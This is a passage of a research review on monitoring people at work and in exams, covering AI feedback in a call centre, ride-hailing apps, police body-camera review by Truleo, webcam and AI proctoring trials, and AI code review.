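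The true source of the feedback and a few facts about each employee accounted for 85% of the variation in how much employees improved. That share is surprisingly high for any measure of human performance, especially one that depends on whether people in debt decide to pay. The company sponsored the experiment and worked on the analysis, and a confidentiality agreement prevents the researchers from releasing the full data. An independent replication would therefore be more valuable than usual, particularly because so much writing on AI feedback relies on these two percentages.

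The system also used older technology: Word2Vec, a method for turning words into numbers that predates the large language models behind today's chatbots. None of the employees had received feedback from an AI before. A newer system might give better advice, which would increase the deployment effect. Tong and colleagues suggest that the disclosure effect may fade as people get used to AI, but it could also grow, because a more capable AI is a more believable threat to a call-centre job.

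### Does experience protect workers?

The AI label lowered daily collections mainly among the newest employees. The drop was about 766 units for those with less than two months at the company and about 826 for those with two or three months. For employees with four months or more, the drop was too small to distinguish from zero.

Tong and colleagues think longer-serving employees felt safer because they had more allies in the company. But nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months. The company considers employees seasoned enough to coach newcomers after six months, which is plausible in a business with high turnover. Turnover could also explain the result, because the people most worried about AI or least suited to the job may have already left. The experiment could not randomly assign tenure, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that tenure may stand in for something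 else.

The paper suggests giving AI feedback to experienced employees and human feedback to new ones, but its results count against this. AI feedback raised daily collections by about 1,420 units on average. Unless it helped new employees much less than others, they would still have gained about 600 units from it after subtracting the loss from disclosing that it came from AI. Feedback from managers would have avoided the fear but trained them less well.

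### Keeping the AI secret

The best results at Omega Corp came from employees who did not know that an AI was assessing them, but Tong and colleagues do not recommend that employers hide their monitoring software. They accept that employees have a right to know when machines monitor them, but argue that a legal duty to disclose should come with explanations of the system and support for retraining. Without these, they believe, disclosure causes anxiety and lost output and helps no one.

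That last claim leaves out what workers can do with the information. Someone who knows that software assesses their calls can dispute a mistake, ask a union to negotiate over how the company uses the scores, or look for another job. None of these would raise collections within a month, so the experiment would not have measured them as benefits.

The experiment also did not measure what happens when people discover that they were secretly monitored. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) describes how Seattle's police department tried out Truleo, a program that transcribes body-camera footage and assesses how officers behave. Officers' union representatives learned of it from media reports. "They were indeed spying on us," said the union's president, who did not object to the software itself but wanted to negotiate over its use. The department cancelled its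 contract in early 2023. This case shows that a month of good results from concealed monitoring is an incomplete estimate of its value, although one case cannot establish how often workers find out and object.

A company might keep part of the benefit more honestly by having an AI draft the feedback and a manager check it, discuss it with the employee and be open about where it came from. Tong and colleagues cite an experiment by Jia and colleagues (2020) in which managers with strong interpersonal skills communicated AI-written feedback better than the AI did on its own. Employees in the Omega experiment always saw a single source of feedback, so it is unclear how much of the 5.4% loss a manager's openly acknowledged involvement would prevent.

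### Workers who calculate and workers who don't

Feedback can only help people who want to do what the employer is asking, and the employees in an older call-centre experiment had a reason to cheat. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how closely a company checked its employees and observed how much they cheated. Many behaved as the "rational cheater" theory predicts, cheating more when they were less likely to be caught. But many others did not respond to the change in monitoring, and how employees responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

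More checking should improve the conduct of people who weigh their chances of being caught. It will do little for those who were honest anyway, and could do harm if they take it as a sign of distrust. The two groups call for different policies, but an employer cannot easily tell them apart beforehand. The effect of the same software may also vary greatly between workplaces, depending on who works there. The experiment did not involve AI, but there is no obvious reason why people who respond to the odds of detection would ignore them when software does the detecting.

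Linking pay to a useful measure can also give workers a reason to cheat. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports a field experiment with more than 80 workers who made over 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers based on their performance relative to others raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but it also led to considerable cheating and to workers sabotaging one another. A call centre that ranks its agents by an AI score and links pay to the ranking gives them a similar incentive. If the centre measured only the scores, it might mistake some of the cheating for better work.

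### Drivers under an app

Ride-hailing companies record every trip, so researchers can study drivers' conduct without asking them about it. In *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared the routes of Uber and taxi drivers who made the same journeys at the same times. On metered airport trips, taxi drivers took routes that were 8% longer on average than those of Uber drivers. The detours were longer for passengers from out of town, who were less likely to notice.

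The taxi drivers took longer detours when passengers were strangers to the city, which traffic or a lack of skill would not explain. This suggests that the drivers were padding fares. The researchers also looked at drivers who moved from taxis to Uber, which helps rule out the possibility that Uber attracts more honest people.

It is much harder to tell which part of Uber made the difference. The app records the route, but it also suggests one, lets passengers rate the driver, and calculates the fare differently. A taxi company that only added tracking software might not get the same result. The study is good evidence that a platform as a whole can prevent a particular kind of cheating, but weak evidence about the effect of monitoring alone.

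A route is also unusually easy to check, because software can compare it with the shortest one, but courtesy is harder to check. Wang, Wang and Li (2024), in *Does algorithmic control facilitate platform workers' deviant behavior toward customers?*, sent three rounds of questionnaires to 377 ride-hailing drivers in China. They use ego depletion, the idea that people can use up their self-control, to explain why closely controlled drivers still mistreat customers. They argue that the app's constant demands leave drivers with too little self-control to stay polite when a passenger annoys them.

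The survey is better evidence of how drivers feel than of what they do. Drivers may not admit to being rude, and those who are already exhausted may experience the same app as more controlling. Spreading the questions over three rounds reduces this problem but does not remove it. Psychologists have also struggled to reproduce ego depletion in large experiments. A stronger test would use complaint records from cities where a platform tightened its rules at different times. If complaints rose soon after each change, but not in cities where the rules had not yet changed, the software would be a more likely cause than the kind of driver the platform attracts.

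Platforms measure drivers' courtesy through customer ratings. According to *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Uber, TaskRabbit and Upwork feed ratings into algorithms that help determine which workers customers see, who qualifies for incentives and who keeps their access to work. The software may process ratings consistently, but customers are accountable to almost nobody for the ratings they give, and a prejudiced or unreasonable customer can lower a worker's score. This gives workers a reason to please customers even when it conflicts with good judgement, such as when a passenger late for a flight wants the driver to speed.

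### Scores that nobody can explain

Freelancers on such platforms may not know how ratings and other data combine into a score. In *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Rahman drew on more than three years of interviews, observations and records from a platform that had introduced a secret formula for evaluating them. The freelancers wanted high scores because their work depended on them, but they could not tell how to earn them. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores. Others limited what they did on the platform, so that less could count against them. Their reactions depended partly on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had recently fallen.

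This gives reason to doubt that secrecy will prevent gaming. In the card experiment with secret audits, people had one chance to lie and could learn nothing from the result. Freelancers keep receiving new scores, so they can test theories about them. Their theories may be wrong, because a score can change for reasons unrelated to what they just tried. They then spend time on useless rituals, or turn down an unusual client who seems risky even though they could have done the work well.

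Keeping the formula secret therefore prevents workers from gaming it, but does some harm to those who would have followed it honestly. Publishing it helps those workers but lets others game it. A company might do better to explain what it wants and why, let workers appeal mistakes, and keep secret only which pieces of work it will check closely. That would give honest workers something to aim for without telling cheats when they are safe. Rahman's interviews can show how people react to secret scores, but not whether this compromise would work better.

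### What hundreds of results average out to

Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, pooled 94 independent samples with 23,461 people to estimate the average effects of monitoring. They found that electronic monitoring increases stress, and found no evidence that it improves performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, reached much the same conclusion with 70 samples. Both teams had many of the same studies available, so the second result is not fully independent of the first.

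Siegel and colleagues report their results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Average correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or mistreating colleagues | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.11 is small. If half of the workers in a group were monitored, it would correspond to a gap in stress of

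d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.22 / 0.994 ≈ 0.22

standard deviations. The average monitored worker would then be more stressed than about 59% of unmonitored workers, instead of 50%. That is much less dramatic than some accounts of workplace surveillance suggest, though a small average can include some people who are badly affected. A small increase in stress is also harder to justify if the employer gets no better work in return.

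The result for performance did not match the prediction Siegel and colleagues had registered in advance. They expected monitoring to go with better performance, as an earlier meta-analysis by Backhaus (2019) had found. Monitoring was also positively correlated with counterproductive behaviour, which employers often install monitoring to prevent. Workers may retaliate against what they see as distrust, but companies may also be more likely to monitor places where people already misbehave. Some of the pooled studies cannot separate these explanations.

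### How an average of zero can mislead

Monitoring can affect performance in individual workplaces even when the average correlation is zero. The average would be zero, for example, if the correlation were 0.2 in half of the workplaces and −0.2 in the other half. Nagin's call-centre study suggests how this could happen even within one company, since employees there reacted differently to the same checks.

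Pooling also combines studies of very different activities. In one experiment discussed by Siegel and colleagues, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Another, by Gosnell and colleagues (2020), involved airline captains, who cut their fuel use most when they had a target to meet. An airline would learn little about its captains from an average that included the peg task. According to Siegel and colleagues, laboratory studies probably underestimate the relationships found in real workplaces. Most of the field research took place in call centres, where the work is so standardised that monitoring is easy and workers have little discretion to lose.

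Some features of monitoring seem to matter. Ravid and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, although stress rose regardless of the features they examined. Siegel and colleagues found signs that performance targets and feedback worsen monitoring's effects on stress and satisfaction. This is compatible with the benefits of feedback at Omega Corp and of targets for the airline captains, because people can do better work while enjoying it less. An employer that looks only at output would not notice the stress and dissatisfaction until people started to leave.

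The purpose of monitoring should matter too, as it did in the experiments on imaginary jobs. Siegel and colleagues give the example of location tracking, which can be used to check up on workers or to help rescuers find them after an accident. In *AI-Powered Performance Feedback*, Tsai also considers who controls the system, distinguishing AI feedback meant for development, AI feedback meant for control, and systems that workers' representatives help to design. These distinctions are useful, but they come from a few case studies and an imagined scenario, which cannot show that giving workers a say improves their conduct.

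In most comparisons of this kind, a company that monitors openly may also pay better or have kinder managers, so its workers might have been happier anyway. To learn whether transparency helps, an employer would have to introduce the same software in all its offices and randomly choose which ones get a full explanation and which get a minimal one. The Omega experiment came close, but it varied only the name on the feedback, not how much the company explained.

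The averages also include few studies of AI monitoring. Much of the research concerns software that counted keystrokes or calls, or managers who listened in electronically. Employees got a record of how much they had done, often without useful advice on how to improve. At Omega Corp, the content of the advice made the biggest difference. The meta-analyses therefore give employers good reason to doubt that monitoring alone improves work, but they don't rule out that an AI which interprets the work and explains workers' mistakes would do better.

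### AI review of police body cameras

Police departments offer a rare chance to compare AI review with almost no review. Most American officers now wear cameras, but supervisors have time to watch only a tiny fraction of the footage, so officers know that they are being recorded and that probably nobody will watch. Software such as Truleo can review all of the footage.

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026), by Adams, McLean and Alpert, reports two preregistered randomised trials. According to NHPR's coverage of the first results, the trials took place in the police department of Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office of Richland County, South Carolina. Both compared control groups with officers whose footage AI software reviewed. In the department under a consent decree, a legal agreement to reform, substandard professionalism fell significantly. In the agency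 without outside oversight, highly professional encounters became more common. Their rate nearly doubled among the monitored Richland deputies who could see their results, according to an early summary of the research.

The researchers call the findings "mixed but positive", which is fair. Each agency showed only one improvement, either less bad conduct or more good conduct, and the evidence for the software would be stronger if both agencies had shown both. Adams and colleagues think the setting shaped the effect, and an agency under a legal agreement may well concentrate on avoiding bad encounters. With only two agencies, chance or any other difference between them could also explain the pattern.

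How supervisors used the results may also have mattered. According to the National Policing Institute, the software in Richland County mostly alerted them to highly professional behaviour, which gave them a chance to praise it. The police chief of Alameda, California, told NHPR that he used Truleo to find and praise officers who had stayed calm while members of the public swore at them. A supervisor who looked only at complaints would never see those encounters. Praise should cause less resentment than monitoring for discipline does. But neither trial appears to have varied how supervisors used the results, so the effect of praise is unknown.

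*AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports less encouraging results from a third trial, in which researchers randomly assigned officers in Apache Junction and Casa Grande, Arizona, to six months with or without Truleo. Monitored officers received more ratings of high professionalism in both departments, but the differences were not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell significantly in some analyses of the two departments together, depending on how the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

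The Arizona trial was probably too small to detect a moderate effect, so its results do not contradict the others. The fall in use of force deserves a larger test because records of force cover what officers did to people, whereas officers can raise a professionalism rating just by choosing their words. Departments rely partly on officers to report force, so researchers would ideally check those reports against the footage too.

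### Twenty-five words

Officers can learn Truleo's rules. One rule credits an officer with professionalism for using more than 25 words to explain something. Some officers told the researchers that they were deliberately following the software's rules. Ian Adams, who led the trials in Aurora and Richland County, was unsure how much that mattered, asking NHPR, "Does it matter that there's not a true change of heart?"

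An officer's motive matters less than whether the rewarded behaviour does any good. NHPR describes research led by Stanford psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt on nearly 600 traffic stops in Oakland. Her team found that stops were more likely to escalate when officers began by giving orders instead of reasons. If explaining the reason for a stop keeps drivers calm, an officer who does it only for the score still makes the stop safer. The study cannot prove that explaining has this effect, because officers may give orders when they already expect trouble.

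An officer could also reach 25 words with empty talk, much as the caption writers padded their text for ChatGPT. That would raise the score without helping the driver.

Researchers can expose such padding by checking the program against human observers, but only if they repeat the check after officers have learned the rules. *Artificial intelligence in police research* tested AI ratings on footage that people had already coded for a trial of de-escalation training, and found that all five of the AI's measures correlated with some of the human ones. The officers in that earlier trial had no reason to tailor their words to the software. A measure that tracks good conduct well under those conditions can lose much of its accuracy once officers' careers depend on it.

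For the same reason, *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil-liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent tests of the software's claimed benefits. In a good test, people would rate a sample of encounters involving monitored and unmonitored officers without knowing which officers were monitored. The test would also count complaints, injuries and searches that found nothing. If these measures improved along with the scores, it would hardly matter to the public whether officers had changed their minds or only learned the rules.

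## Trials of webcam and AI proctoring in exams

An exam mark does not show whether a student worked out the answers or got them from a friend. If marks fall when someone is watching, students may be cheating less or finding it harder to think.

### How proctoring software works

Proctoring means supervising people while they take an exam. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of online proctoring. In live proctoring, a person watches the student through a webcam during the exam. In recorded proctoring, someone can review the video and computer logs afterwards. In automated proctoring, software flags suspicious events for a person to review. It may track the student's eyes, look for a second face or listen for voices. Some products also lock the browser so that the student cannot open other websites. The lock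 prevents some cheating even if nobody is watching, so a trial of such a product measures the effect of the lock as well as the effect of monitoring.

Proctorio, a widely used system, gives each student a suspicion score from 0 to 100. As Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, the teacher can decide how much weight to give events such as head movements, noise or leaving the room. The system also counts "abnormalities", or differences between a student's behaviour and the average for the group. A student who fidgets more than the rest of the class could therefore look suspicious without doing anything wrong.

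The flags are meant to save reviewers from watching hours of video. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (Shih, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built at the language-learning company Duolingo that finds moments when a test taker looked in similar directions. A reviewer who notices one odd glance to the left can then quickly check for others.

Many exam recordings are never reviewed by a person. The proctoring company ProctorU explained in Times Higher Education why it had stopped offering proctoring by AI alone. Institutions were supposed to check the flags themselves, but only 11% of the sessions ProctorU recorded were being reviewed. ProctorU also sells live proctoring, so it had a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses of the cheaper service.

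### Two explanations for lower marks

Suppose that monitored students score g points lower than unmonitored ones. This gap has two parts:

g = c + t,

where c is the number of points that monitoring stops students from gaining by cheating, and t is the number they lose because monitoring impairs their thinking. A large c means that monitoring makes marks more accurate. A large t means that it makes them less accurate, and unfair to students who are easily distracted.

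Randomly choosing which students to monitor gives a good estimate of g but cannot separate c from t. To separate them, researchers also have to vary the opportunity to cheat. They could, for example, put all students in a room with no phones or internet access and turn on webcam monitoring for a random half. Cheating would be nearly impossible for everyone, so c would be close to zero and any gap would be t. Researchers could also mix in questions that cheating doesn't help with. Any gap on those questions would again be t.

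Researchers can also look for traces of cheating in exam data. Klijn, Mdaghri Alaoui and Vorsatz (2022), in *Academic integrity in on-line exams*, studied an unmonitored exam taken by almost 500 students in Spain. The students received the problems in different orders and could not return to earlier ones, and the software recorded when they answered. If students do better on a problem after others have seen it, they are probably sharing answers. A trial that combined this method with random monitoring could estimate how much cheating the monitoring prevented.

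### Trials with live proctors and recordings

The largest of the randomised trials with detailed results used a live proctor. Sarmiento Barbieri, Chiang and Vázquez (2024), in *Do Human Proctors and Anxiety Affect Exam Scores in Open-book Online Exams?*, studied 567 students on a macroeconomics course in Illinois. Each student took three online midterm exams and had to take one of them, chosen at random, in a classroom in front of a proctor. Students could use books and notes in every exam but were not allowed to work together.

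Monitored students scored 7.8 points lower out of 100, roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. The group averages show gaps of about 5, 8 and 10 points in the first, second and third exams. (One of the paper's regressions puts the second gap at 16 points, which does not match these averages.)

Some students also seem to have stayed away when they were due to be monitored. In the monitored group, 13% have no mark for the second exam and 21% have none for the third, while almost every unmonitored student has a mark. If the missing students were weaker than average, the simple averages understate the gap. The trial changed the location as well as the monitoring, so sitting in a classroom could explain some of the gap.

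In *Can we stay one step ahead of cheaters?*, Vazquez and Chiang (2021) found that unmonitored students scored over 11% higher on average than monitored ones. They ran one experiment with live proctors in a face-to-face course and another with web-based proctoring in an online course. The live proctors had a much larger effect, but the courses differed in other ways. Students who meet in lectures may find it easier to share answers, which would give a live proctor more cheating to prevent. An early account of the experiments, which had 495 participants, supports this explanation. Vazquez and Sarmiento Barbieri (2018) concluded there that most of the cheating was students on the same course helping one another.

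Alessio, Malay and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction of Proctoring and Student Major on Online Test Performance*, tested recorded proctoring on 97 students of medical terminology. Each student took two quizzes with a webcam recording and a locked browser, and two without. Monitoring made no significant difference to marks on the first two quizzes. On the third and fourth, which covered harder material, monitored students scored about 7 and 9 points lower. The researchers assigned the order of monitored and unmonitored quizzes by class, across six classes, so chance differences between classes matter more than if they had randomised students individually.

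The monitored students also finished faster on every quiz except the first. Alessio and colleagues suggest that unmonitored students spent the extra time looking up answers, which is plausible for a subject that consists largely of memorised terms. But shorter times are weak evidence that students have stopped cheating, because monitoring can also make people hurry. One student told Kwapisz and colleagues that they rushed through the exam because being monitored was so uncomfortable. Another worked quickly so that the instructor would have a shorter video to review and fewer flags to consider.

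### Inferring cheating from the pattern of marks

Other researchers have tried to detect cheating by measuring how well students' characteristics predict their marks. Good students normally do better in exams, but cheating weakens this link by letting less able students get high marks. In *Cheating in online courses*, Dendir and Maxwell (2020) compared marks before and after two online courses introduced webcam recording. Once recording began, marks fell and students' characteristics predicted them better. Dendir and Maxwell concluded that students had been cheating before.

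In *A Robust Examination of Cheating on Unproctored Online Exams*, Fendler, Beard and Godbey (2024) trace this method to a 2008 study by Harmon and Lambrinos. In that study, student characteristics such as grade average and age explained 50% of the variation in marks on a supervised final exam but only 8% on an unsupervised one. The two groups had 24 and 38 students. Dendir and Maxwell had far more data (227 monitored and 421 unmonitored exams), but they compared different students in different years and used only age and grade average as predictors.

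Monitoring can make grade averages predict exam marks better even if it prevents no cheating, because it can impair weaker students' thinking more. Suppose a one-point difference in grade average goes with a 10-point difference in exam marks. If grade averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and all other influences on marks have a combined standard deviation of 8 points, grade averages explain 5²/(5² + 8²), or 28%, of the variation in marks. Suppose also that nobody cheats, but monitoring upsets weaker students more, so that the 10-point difference grows to 14. Grade averages then explain 7²/(7² + 8²), or 43%. In the Illinois trial, students with low grade averages lost more marks under monitoring, which could mean that they had been cheating more or that the proctor bothered them more.

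Fendler and colleagues used the same method on 741 finance students and could compare each student's marks with and without supervision. They also found signs that cheating increased with each unsupervised exam, which they attribute to students learning how to cheat. That might explain why the gap in Illinois grew from one exam to the next. But their students took the supervised final exam in a classroom, so the location changed along with the supervision, as it did in Illinois.

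Unmonitored exams can still be informative. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, analysed nearly 2,000 students who took supervised exams in person and unsupervised ones online in the spring of 2020. The two sets of marks were highly correlated, but a high correlation would not reveal cheating that raised everyone's marks equally. The students had also moved online suddenly at the start of the pandemic, so they had little time to learn how to cheat, and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

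### Does being watched make students think worse?

Anxiety is the most studied way monitoring could impair thinking. In the Illinois trial, monitoring lowered scores by about 4 points among students who reported low test anxiety, 7 points among those with moderate anxiety, and 11 points among those with high anxiety. The evidence for a difference between the low and high groups is fairly weak (p < 0.1). Anxious students may also be less prepared, and so lose more when monitoring keeps them from getting a friend's help. When Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues also accounted for grade averages, the estimates for anxiety were no longer statistically significant.

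*21st Century Assessment* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2019) compared 44 psychology students who took a final exam at home, with a live proctor watching by webcam, with 587 who took it in a supervised test centre. Average marks were almost identical, at 155 and 156 out of 200. More anxious students did worse in both groups, but the link was stronger at home (correlations of −0.44 and −0.17, p = 0.06). Remote monitoring may therefore have lowered anxious students' marks without changing the average.

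The researchers did not randomly assign students to the two settings, and both groups had a human proctor, so the study cannot isolate the effect of monitoring itself. Other comparisons of remote and in-person proctoring have conflicting results. *Changes in Academic Performance after Transitioning to Remote Proctoring* (Hall, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) found that first-year pharmacy students' marks fell after they moved from in-person to remote proctoring. *Remote versus on-site proctored exam*, a pilot study of a medical exam, found no difference.

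*The fear of big brother* (2022) compared monitored with unmonitored exams, using surveys of 1,760 students in 105 courses at a Dutch university during the pandemic. Students reported more anxiety in monitored exams, but their performance and temptation to cheat did not differ. However, the university did not choose at random which exams to monitor, so differences between the exams could have hidden an effect. The surveys also asked about temptation and did not measure how many students cheated.

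*Watching you watching me* (McClure Brenchley, Merges and Sabourin, 2026) tested whether monitoring itself lowers marks, with 112 students in three online psychology courses. In each course, one group had online proctoring for its first exam and the other had none. The monitored students scored lower even when the exam was open-book, and in a statistical analysis, test anxiety accounted for part of the gap.

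Open-book exams remove the advantage of secretly using notes, so lower scores under monitoring in those exams are some evidence that it impairs thinking. But students can still cheat by asking someone else, as many apparently did in the economics courses. The link between anxiety and lower scores is also inconclusive, because students who had counted on a friend's help may become anxious when monitoring prevents it, and then score lower because they don't know the answers. A better test would give a random half of the monitored students a practice session with the software. If practice made them calmer and raised their marks, anxiety would be a much more likely cause of the lower scores.

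### Tests that are hard to cheat on

If monitoring mainly prevents cheating, it should lower scores most where cheating helps most. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Steger and colleagues of 49 studies of ability tests. Unmonitored people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on average, so the typical unmonitored person scored higher than about 58% of monitored people. The gap was larger on tests whose answers were easy to find online. It did not differ significantly between tests with and without important consequences.

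This pattern is some of the best evidence that preventing cheating accounts for much of the gap, because it is not obvious why anxiety would affect only the questions that a search engine can answer. However, the studies date from 2001 to 2017, and chatbots can now answer many questions that a web search could not.

Scherrer and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to separating c from t. Their intelligence test included memory tasks, which people can cheat on by taking notes or photographing the screen, and speed tasks, on which cheating only wastes time. The researchers randomly split people who agreed to webcam recording into a group of 74 to be recorded and a group of 75 not to be. A third group of 77 had refused recording.

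Monitoring had no significant effect on scores overall. Recorded people scored slightly lower on memory than the other groups, and slightly higher on reasoning and speed. Monitoring would produce this pattern if it stopped some cheating without impairing thinking, but the differences between the two randomised groups could easily be due to chance. The only ability with a significant difference was producing ideas, where recorded people outscored those who had refused recording. People who refuse recording may differ in other ways, so this does not show that recording makes people more creative.

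The experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss. The recorded group also happened to be better educated (46% had university degrees, compared with 21% of the unrecorded group), which could have hidden some harm. Participants were paid regardless of their score, so they had little reason to cheat or feel anxious. The researchers saw cheating in only 4% of the recorded group, but they watched most of the video at eight times normal speed and could not see what happened off camera.

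### How little of this concerns AI

The main studies look different when sorted by who was watching.

| Who or what watched | Study | Comparison | Marks under monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the room | Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues | No proctor | 7.8 points lower |
| Person in the room, or web-based proctoring | Vazquez and Chiang | No proctor | Lower, especially with a person in the room |
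| Person on a webcam | Woldeab and Brothen (2019) | Person in a test centre | Same on average |
| Recording and locked browser | Alessio and colleagues | Neither | 7 to 9 points lower on the last two quizzes |
| Recording and locked browser | *Cheating in online courses* | Earlier students with neither | Lower |
| Recording | Scherrer and colleagues | No recording | No significant difference |
| Online proctoring service | McClure Brenchley and colleagues | No proctoring | Lower |
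| Online proctoring | *The fear of big brother* | Other exams without it | No difference |

None of these studies isolated the effect of AI flagging. Web-based proctoring services may use it, but a student who is also recorded could be reacting to the camera, to the person who might watch the video later or to the software. To isolate the AI's effect, a trial would have to record everyone and tell a random half that software would also analyse the recording.

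Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, surveyed 237 students whose exams Proctorio monitored with AI flagging. Most agreed that monitored exams were more stressful, but worry about being wrongly flagged did not directly lower their marks. Because every student was monitored, the study cannot show how AI monitoring affected average marks. Respondents also had much better marks than non-respondents, so the survey may have missed the students who struggled most under the software.

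### Missed cheats and false alarms

Proctoring software may deter cheating without being able to detect it. Bergmans and colleagues recruited 30 computer science students to take a mock exam under Proctorio. They asked six to cheat and five to act nervously, and the rest behaved normally. Proctorio flagged none of the students. Human reviewers, who used the software's output as a guide, caught one of the six cheaters and wrongly suspected one honest student.

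These numbers are too small to give reliable rates. A system that caught a third of all cheats would miss all six about 9% of the time. One that wrongly flagged 10% of honest students would flag none of the 24 about 8% of the time. The cheats also had more technical skill than most students. Even so, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) notes that there is little peer-reviewed evidence that remote proctoring detects cheating.

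Bergmans and colleagues compare online proctoring to a placebo, because it may deter students who believe it works. Most of their participants expected it to work. The deterrent effect could disappear once students tell one another how rarely the software catches anyone. Keeping the detection rules secret might delay this, although secrecy did not make people more honest with a machine auditor in the card-drawing experiment.

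The number of false alarms depends on how an institution uses the suspicion scores. Bergmans and colleagues cite a Dutch university's recommendation to review the 20% of students with the highest scores. Under that rule, one student in five is reviewed even if nobody cheats. The digital-rights group EFF said a review of the flags from a California bar exam revealed a "high false-positive rate".

A review protects honest students only if the reviewers are willing to reject the software's alerts. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, tested this on the Duolingo English Test, which some people take to apply to universities abroad. One of the test's AI models analyses typing rhythm to detect whether people are copying a text. The researchers attached fake alerts to 170 tests that had already passed the normal checks and mixed them in with the reviewers' real work. Reviewers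 rejected only 50% of the fake alerts. Duolingo then told them not to uphold an alert unless the video showed suspicious behaviour. In a second experiment with another 170 tests, reviewers rejected 71%.

The real model wrongly flags about 1% of people who are not copying, which would mean about 100 false alerts per 10,000 honest test takers. If reviewers treated these false alerts like the fake ones, they would uphold about 50 under the old instructions and 29 under the new. If a system used ten kinds of alert instead of one, each with a 1% error rate and independent of the others, nearly 10% of honest people would trigger at least one.

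Under the old instructions, reviewers rejected 68% of fake alerts about Western test takers, but only 40% of those about Indian test takers and 18% of those about Chinese test takers. The new instructions raised these figures to 87%, 58% and 71%. Each group contained 30 people or fewer, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The stricter instructions may also have let more cheats through, because reviewers rejected 13% of genuine alerts, up from 9%. Nobody knows how many of those alerts were correct. If all of them were, the instructions would have made reviewers better at telling correct alerts from incorrect ones (their sensitivity, d′, rose from about 1.3 to 1.7) and also less inclined to uphold alerts in general.

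### Sitting still for the camera

Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 American students with disabilities who had taken monitored online exams. Several described trying to keep still, sit up straight or stare at the screen. One who bites her nails put up a sign reminding herself to keep her hands out of her mouth. Another worried about looking down at scrap paper, even though the exam allowed it. A student with ADHD tried to suppress repetitive movements and found this harder as their anxiety grew.

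Seven of the 16 said that monitoring made it harder to focus, because they felt anxious or were concentrating on their own behaviour. Trying to look innocent would impair thinking differently from ordinary nerves, since it takes attention away from the exam. It could also affect students who are not generally anxious but move in ways the software treats as abnormal.

Human proctors can cause the same problem. One student with poor eyesight leaned towards the screen and used a magnifier, as she was entitled to. A live proctor flagged her so often that the exam ended halfway through, and the proctor told her this was the procedure. When she retook the exam, a more lenient proctor flagged her less.

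The researchers chose students with disabilities, most of whom already felt anxious or stressed in exams, so the interviews cannot show how common these reactions are. A few participants said they could forget about the monitoring, and one preferred not to see the proctor. *Medical Students’ Perspectives on Online Proctoring During Remote Digital Progress Test* found that medical students generally did not have a negative attitude towards online proctoring.

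Universities could test whether the fear of false flags lowers marks. They would keep the camera on for everyone and tell a random half, truthfully, that the software ignores fidgeting and glances away from the screen. If those students moved more naturally and scored higher on questions that cheating could not help with, the flagging rules would have been impairing the other students' thinking. A university could then relax those rules and still watch for a second person in the room.

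## Records and interviews from software teams that use AI code review

Proctoring software looks for signs of cheating and ignores whether the answers are any good. An AI code reviewer judges the work itself.

Programmers who share a piece of software rarely change it without a colleague's review. A programmer submits a proposed change, which many platforms call a pull request. A colleague reads it, comments on particular lines and asks for corrections. Once the colleague approves, the programmer can merge the change into the software. Besides catching mistakes, review helps programmers learn from the comments and helps reviewers understand code they did not write.

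Many teams have added an AI reviewer that can comment on code within minutes, often before any colleague has looked at it. A person usually still decides whether to merge the code. The AI monitors the programmer who wrote it, checking their work and posting its findings where the team can see them. It mostly advises the human reviewer, although its comments may also show what the reviewer missed.

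### Answering to colleagues

Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, asked 16 software engineers why they felt answerable for the quality of their code. The engineers gave four main reasons: their own standards, professional integrity, reputation and pride in the code. The researchers then held four focus groups of five or six engineers. Each group spent an hour on a review by colleagues and another on a review by a large language model.

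In the first hour, the author had to explain the code, and the colleagues who commented on it became partly responsible for the result. In the second hour, this shared responsibility broke down. The engineers doubted that the model was reliable, and there was no human reviewer to share the responsibility. Alami and colleagues conclude that "one cannot be accountable to an LLM".

Accountability theory would predict a loss when AI review replaces peer review, because peer reviewers raise objections that authors must answer and often cannot foresee. An AI reviewer can also raise unexpected objections, but it will not think less of an author who has no good answer. The change might weaken pride and personal standards less than concern for reputation, which needs an audience.

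The focus groups cannot show how much less answerable engineers feel in practice. Every group did the peer review first, so tiredness or comparison with the livelier first hour could have affected the second. The study also did not measure the quality of the code, and engineers who feel less answerable may still write it just as carefully.

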